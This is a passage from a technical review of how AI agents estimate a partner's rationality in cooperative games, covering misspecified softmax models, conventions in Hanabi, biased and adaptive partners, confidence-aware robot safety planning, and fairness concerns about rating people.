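Other studies compare how models and people play. Teo (2026), in *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines*, reviews 15 studies from 2022 to 2026 and finds that, compared with people, language models tend to play closer to game-theoretic predictions in guessing games but coordinate less well. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) cites recent findings that more capable models reason towards Nash equilibria and away from human behaviour. These results are only indirect evidence of what a model expects of people, because a model could play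 rationally while correctly predicting that its partner won't.

Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, tested how well language models predict people, using 10,050 human decisions in games with several rounds. They compared 120 pairs of models, each made up of a base model, trained only to continue text, and an aligned version, trained further to give answers people approve of. The base model predicted people better in 213 of 235 valid comparisons. Telling the models to predict what a human would do, or to take the role of a naive player, did not eliminate this advantage.

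The aligned models did better in one-shot games, where their predictions were closer to Nash equilibria, and on choices between gambles. This is compatible with the overestimate that Liu and colleagues found, because a model can predict these choices better than its base version and still overestimate how rational people are.

In the multi-round games, aligned models also predicted the first round better but lost this advantage as the history of play grew. Shapira and colleagues attribute this to behaviour such as reciprocity and retaliation, which depends on earlier rounds. An aligned model that overestimates its partner in joint-or-solo would soon see the partner idle, but would correct the error only if it used that history well.

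## When one number does not describe the partner

A longer record can correct a wrong estimate of τ if the partner's mistakes follow the softmax rule. If they follow another pattern, the estimator still returns the best-fitting number, and the response model uses that number as a full description of the partner. *Epistemic Traps* (2026) calls a learner's set of models misspecified when it does not include the true process. In that case, more data can make the estimate more stable without making the predictions accurate.

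### A competent partner with another convention

The matrix game from Mahlau and colleagues has two conventions, each of which is a Nash equilibrium:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Ego agent takes the ambitious action | 4 | 0 |
| Ego agent takes the safer action | 1 | 2 |

A partner who has learned the lesser convention always refuses, and so gets the lowest estimate allowed.

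Mahlau and colleagues write that both players then keep to the lesser equilibrium, which scores 2. This doesn't follow if the estimate of τ can't go below 0, as in Albatross's training range. At τ = 0, the ego agent takes the ambitious action because it is the better reply to random play, so the pair scores 0 in every round, even though the partner is perfectly predictable. A negative τ describes a partner who prefers worse actions. The ego agent would switch to the safer action only if the estimate could fall below about −0.27, where the predicted chance of cooperation is under 40%.

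The ego agent could do better by keeping a belief over what the partner expects. A partner with τ = 2 who expects the safer action refuses 88% of the time, because refusing is worth 2 and cooperating is worth 1. If this kind of partner and a random one start out equally likely, five refusals in a row make this kind 17 times as likely as the random one. The ego agent would then take the safer action and earn 2.

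Language models can also fail because they follow different conventions. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) describes a game of Hanabi between Gemini 3 Pro and GPT 5.2. In Hanabi, players see their partner's cards but not their own, and give hints so that the team can play each colour in numerical order. Gemini's hint marked two of GPT's cards as 1s. One was a red 1 that GPT could safely play, and the other was a useless yellow 1 that an earlier hint had already marked. Gemini expected GPT to play the newly marked card. GPT assumed that a cooperative partner would never hint at a useless card, so it took both to be playable. It played the one marked first, the yellow 1, and the team lost its only life. GPT's move was a serious mistake given the actual cards, but it was sensible under GPT's own convention.

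*The Convention Gap* (2026) measures how much Hanabi players rely on such unstated meanings. It calculates how often their plays should fail if hints carry only literal content, then subtracts how often they actually fail. The difference was 26.2 percentage points for pairs of people and −0.6 for simulated pairs of AI agents. An estimator that used only the literal content of hints would therefore classify many sound human plays as reckless. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI* (2026) finds that people differ most from a series of trained agents when a hint points to a card other than the one it marks. It also notes that a fall in score with a new partner shows that a convention existed but not what it was. A low estimate of τ does not identify the convention either.

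### A partner with another goal

Suppose helping in joint-or-solo takes effort, which the partner privately counts as a loss of 3.3 points. If the partner expects the joint job, helping is worth 0.7 to it and idling 0. With τ = 2, it helps 80% of the time. The estimator uses the public score, so it estimates τ as 0.35. A careless partner who doesn't mind the effort and has a τ of 0.35 would help just as often.

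The ego agent takes the joint job with either partner, which is the right choice. But suppose that the next task pays 2 for a successful joint job and 1 for a solo job:

| Partner | Helps when the joint job pays 4 | Helps when the joint job pays 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Careless, doesn't mind effort | 80% | 67% |
| Careful, dislikes effort | 80% | 7% |

Using the estimate of 0.35, the ego agent expects 1.34 points from the joint job and chooses that job. With the partner who dislikes effort, the joint job earns 0.14 points on average, while the solo job would have earned 1.

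This is an example of a general identification problem. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person by a reward function and a planner, which is whatever turns the reward function into behaviour. They prove that any behaviour is compatible with any reward function, because a planner can ignore the reward and produce the observed behaviour regardless. For example, a partner who always idles might:

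- have no goals and idle by habit
- want to idle and be perfectly rational
- want to avoid idling and always choose the worst action for that goal.

Softmax has the same ambiguity, since reversing the signs of both τ and the payoffs leaves every probability unchanged.

Watching for longer doesn't help, because the proof assumes that the observer already knows what the person would do in every state. Preferring simple explanations doesn't help either, because an explanation that reverses both the goal and the planner takes only slightly longer to describe than the original. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, less formally, that the explanations people find reasonable are more complicated than the degenerate ones. They conclude that an observer needs normative assumptions about what people are likely to want or what counts as roughly rational, and that behaviour alone cannot supply them.

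A public score supplies the missing reward function only if the partner cares about that score and nothing else. The ego agent can relax this assumption by assuming instead that partners follow softmax with a positive τ and may have a fixed dislike of effort. It can then tell the two partners in the table apart by watching them in both tasks. But it can infer the goal from the moves only because it has already restricted the possible goals and kinds of error.

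### A partner who is short-sighted

A partner can also share the ego agent's goal but pursue it with a systematic bias. Suppose a short-sighted partner in joint-or-solo helps whenever the reward is immediate and idles whenever it is delayed. If the reward is immediate in eight rounds out of ten, the partner helps 80% of the time, and the estimate is again 0.35. The ego agent predicts an 80% chance of help in every round, so it always takes the joint job and averages 3.2 points. If it recognised the pattern, it would take the solo job in the two rounds with delayed rewards and average 3.8.

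In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) tested what happens when an observer mistakes systematic biases for softmax errors. They simulated people with biases including short-sightedness, excessive optimism and loss aversion. The observer knew the environment and had to infer each person's reward function from their behaviour. If it assumed softmax errors, its inferences could be worse than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its prior.

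In one of their grid worlds, a person who plans only a few steps ahead walks to a small nearby reward because a larger one lies beyond the steps they plan. A softmax observer infers that the distant reward can't be much larger. Each repeat of this walk would strengthen the same wrong conclusion.

In many cases, an inexact model of the bias still worked better than softmax. This was true when the observer assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong strength. It was also true when the observer confused two forms of short-sightedness, one that discounts later rewards heavily and one that ignores everything beyond a fixed number of steps.

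Chan and colleagues also found that a biased person can reveal more than a rational one if the observer has the right model. In a driving simulation with four possible reward functions, drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged similarly under all four, so their behaviour revealed almost nothing about which one they had. Drivers who planned three steps ahead went off the road to overtake if they valued speed enough, and merged otherwise. The short-sighted partner in joint-or-solo is similarly easy to predict, but a single τ makes it look unreliable.

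In a game with a public score, the wrong error model can mislead the ego agent only about what the partner will do.

### A partner whose skill varies between states

A cook may be good at gathering onions but poor at delivering soup. In the earlier Overcooked calculation, a wasted step loses about 0.7 points at 10 steps from delivery but only 0.03 at 40 steps. Suppose that the estimator sees ten choices between progress and wasting a step at each distance:

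| Progress at 40 steps | Progress at 10 steps | Estimate of τ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 0.12 |
| 5 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 8.5 |

At τ = 0.12, the ego agent expects nearly random play everywhere. It may take over the whole kitchen, when it should take over only the deliveries and leave the onions to the partner. The estimate for the second cook is much less misleading. Even at τ = 8.5, softmax predicts progress on only 56% of steps at the longer distance, because the actions there differ so little in value.

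Lerner (2024), in *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality*, replaces the fixed parameter with a function β(s) of the state s. If c(s) is the cost of being in a state, the probability of a path through the states is

P(path) ∝ exp(−Σ β(s) c(s))

where the sum runs over the states on the path. As with τ and the payoffs, only the product of β and c affects behaviour, so data from one person can't show whether the person is careless in a state or just doesn't mind being there. Lerner proposes to use several people who share a goal but differ in where they are skilled.

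The proposal is largely untested. In a small grid world, the method recovered the parameters of simulated agents that followed the model exactly, but Lerner didn't run the planned experiments with human Overcooked data. If a game's shared score is known, the costs are too, so one partner's record could be enough to estimate β(s), but dividing 20 moves among several kinds of state would leave very few for each.

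Horter and colleagues lower the rationality parameter for judgments that are probably biased. The adjustment depends on the answer a person chose as well as on the situation, so a good answer to a question that often misleads people keeps its full weight. This makes sense for learning what people want, but would be risky for measuring a partner's skill. If the ego agent gave less weight to moves that looked mistaken, it would discount evidence of low skill and overestimate the partner.

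### A partner who adapts to the ego agent

Albatross assumes that a partner's policy depends only on the state of the game. Mahlau and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't design it for adaptive partners, such as the tit-for-tat partner in the matrix game, who refuses in the first round and then copies the ego agent's last action.

With a lower limit of 0 on the estimate, the pair scores 4 from the second round on. In the published example, however, the ego agent switches to the safer action in the second round, so the lower limit must be below −0.27. Recomputing the game with such a limit gives:

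| Round | Estimate beforehand | Ego agent | Partner | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Ambitious | Refuses | 0 |
| 2 | Lowest allowed | Safer | Cooperates | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | Ambitious | Refuses | 0 |
| 4 | −0.17 | Ambitious | Cooperates | 4 |
| 5 | 0 | Ambitious | Cooperates | 4 |
| 6 | 0.10 | Ambitious | Cooperates | 4 |

The published table gives scores of 0, 1, 4, 4 and 4. The first 4 comes a round too early, because in round 3 the partner should copy the safer action. In the accompanying text, both players repeat the safer action while the estimate rises to its maximum, but every refusal would lower the estimate.

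With either limit, the pair ends up at the better equilibrium and the estimate rises towards its maximum. That estimate still misdescribes the partner, who would follow the ego agent to the worse equilibrium just as readily. An ego agent that relies on τ cannot represent its influence over the partner's next move.

People also seem to adjust to the agent they play with. In *The Convention Gap*, the gap for human plays was 16.4 points with AI partners, compared with 26.2 in human pairs. The gap was larger when the AI reasoned about intentions than when it didn't, even for the same participants. An estimate made with one agent may therefore not apply when the same person plays with another.

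*Adaptive Shared Control with Online Bounded-Rational Human Behavior Estimation* (2026) discounts old evidence so that a robot can follow changes in a person's behaviour. While the two control a system together, the robot updates a distribution over the person's depth of reasoning and chooses its action in response to the whole distribution. However, the robot can't determine from discounting alone whether its own actions caused a change.

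### Richer models of the partner

An ego agent can still respond well when its description of the partner is wrong. Albatross did about as well as HSP with scripted partners whose behaviour no τ describes. If a partner leaves onions all over the kitchen, the ego agent can use the nearest one without knowing why it is there.

When the description does matter, the ego agent can use a richer model. An example in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) mixes habit with deliberate choice:

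P(a) = ν h(a) + (1 − ν) softmax(a)

Here h is the person's habitual policy, and ν is the probability of acting on it. The softmax part uses the person's own beliefs about what others will do, which need not be correct or form an equilibrium. The model can represent a partner in the matrix game who refuses out of habit, as well as one who refuses because they expect the other player to choose the safer action.

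A richer model has more parameters to estimate from the same actions, and several sets of parameter values may fit equally well. That doesn't matter as long as they all predict the same behaviour. If the partner keeps refusing the ambitious action, the safer action is the right response whatever the reason. The reason matters if the ego agent wants to move the pair to the better equilibrium, because seeing the ego agent take the ambitious action may change a partner's expectations but not its habits.

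### Low rationality as a warning

In robotics, Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, instead use the rationality parameter to measure how well the robot's model currently explains a person's behavior, and call it model confidence. In their main example, a small flying robot crosses a room where someone is walking. Its model predicts that the person will head straight for a known destination, and the robot assigns a probability to each of about ten values of the parameter.

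If the person walks around a coffee spill that the robot doesn't know about, the detour is improbable at high values of the parameter. The robot's belief shifts towards low values, the predicted positions spread out, and it leaves the person more room. Once the person walks as expected again, the predictions narrow. The robot also gradually forgets old observations.

Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them with a simulated robot. They compared the adaptive method with fixed values of 0.05 and 10. When the model was complete, all three performed similarly. In the walks with the unexpected spill, the adaptive robot generally stayed further from the person than the other two did and reached its destination sooner. When people walked to a destination missing from the model, the adaptive robot was several seconds faster and came no closer to them. Because the walks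 were recordings, the people could not react to the robot.

*Safety Assurances for Human-Robot Interaction via Confidence-aware Game-theoretic Human Models* (Tian, Sun and colleagues, 2021) extends the method to drivers who do react. A robot car merging into a roundabout estimates both the other driver's rationality parameter and whether that driver is leading or following. Its safety monitor guards only against manoeuvres that are reasonably likely given these estimates. If neither role explains the driver's behaviour, the monitor goes back to guarding against everything the other car could physically do. *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions* (2022) also updates a belief about model confidence after each human action, and lets designers choose the low-confidence setting based on how wide a range of actions they want to guard against.

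Wider predictions make these robots more cautious, but they don't always lead to caution in a cooperative game. In the matrix game, the widest prediction is random play, and the best response to it is the ambitious action, which scores 0 with a partner who always refuses. Preparing for the worst case works better because the safer action guarantees at least 1 point and earns 2 with this partner.

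In joint-or-solo, however, preparing for the worst case means always working alone, which loses 1 point per round with a perfect partner. The ego agent should therefore do this only when its model has clearly failed.

### Checking the fit

The estimate alone can't reveal such a failure. At τ = 0, softmax gives every sequence of n two-way choices the same probability, 1/2ⁿ, so a partner who always refuses looks no more unusual than one who chooses by tossing a coin.

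The ego agent can detect the difference by comparing softmax with a second model. A simple one predicts each move from the counts of earlier moves, after adding one imaginary move of each kind. It gives a run of n identical moves a probability of 1/(n + 1):

| Refusals in a row | Softmax at τ = 0 | Prediction from counts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 in 32 | 1 in 6 | 5 |
| 10 | 1 in 1,024 | 1 in 11 | 93 |
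| 20 | 1 in 1,048,576 | 1 in 21 | About 50,000 |

After ten refusals, the counts are the better guide. They give another refusal a probability of 11/12, so the ego agent should take the safer action.

Overall counts can still hide a pattern. The estimate for the short-sighted partner matches its total rate of help exactly, so the ego agent has to compare rounds that have immediate rewards with rounds that have delayed ones. Suppose 4 of 20 rounds have delayed rewards and the partner idles in exactly those four. If idling were unrelated to the delay, the chance of this match would be 1 in 4,845. An ego agent that divides the record in many ways will find some patterns by luck, so it should check any pattern against later moves.

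A model can also fit well for the wrong reason. In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) had 12 people guide a robot arm holding a cup. The robot considered several possible aims, such as keeping the cup away from a laptop, and estimated the rationality parameter jointly with the aim. When people avoided the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations produced a high value for the right aim. People also kept the cup away from their own bodies, which wasn't one of the robot's possible aims. Every aim then received a low value, which correctly indicated that an aim was missing.

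From another starting position, some of the paths that avoided the person's body also stayed clear of the laptop, so the robot wrongly became confident that the person wanted to protect the laptop. The opposite error occurred when people tried to keep the cup close to the table. The robot's model included this aim, but its formula favoured lowering the cup immediately, while people lowered it gradually. A single demonstration therefore looked careless, although all 12 together indicated the right aim.

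In another study, 12 people pushed the arm to correct its movements. When the robot's model lacked the aim behind a correction, estimating the parameter led to significantly less incorrect learning than holding it constant. The two methods performed about equally when the model included the aim. Bobu and colleagues note that a robot can still mistake a missing aim for slight carelessness, especially if it considers many possible aims, because one of them will often explain a single action fairly well.

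### Rating people's rationality

Mahlau and colleagues caution that rationality "cannot completely be modeled using a scalar value". They add that anyone applying the method to people must examine fairness, privacy and safety, and consider whether estimating a person's rationality is appropriate at all.

The fairness problem arises because the estimator measures how closely a person's play agrees with the designer's payoffs and with the convention that the proxy model happened to learn. Someone who plays well but follows a different convention can receive the lowest rating. Someone who can't keep up with the game can also receive it, as may have happened in the human Overcooked recordings, and the estimate would then partly reflect the speed of the game.

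People also disagree about what is rational. Armstrong and Mindermann cite one study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and another in which some participants changed their minds about the rational answer to a puzzle after hearing an argument. A designer who chooses the payoffs and the reference policy takes a side in these disagreements.

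Calling the estimate "model confidence" attributes a poor fit to the model instead of the person. This is more accurate, but the calculation is the same, and the agent may still take over the work of someone the model predicts badly. Privacy depends on what happens to the estimate after the game. Albatross needs only the moves from the current episode, so a designer can delete the estimate when the episode ends. A prior based on an online leaderboard, which Mahlau and colleagues suggest for very short games, would carry a person's past results into each new game.
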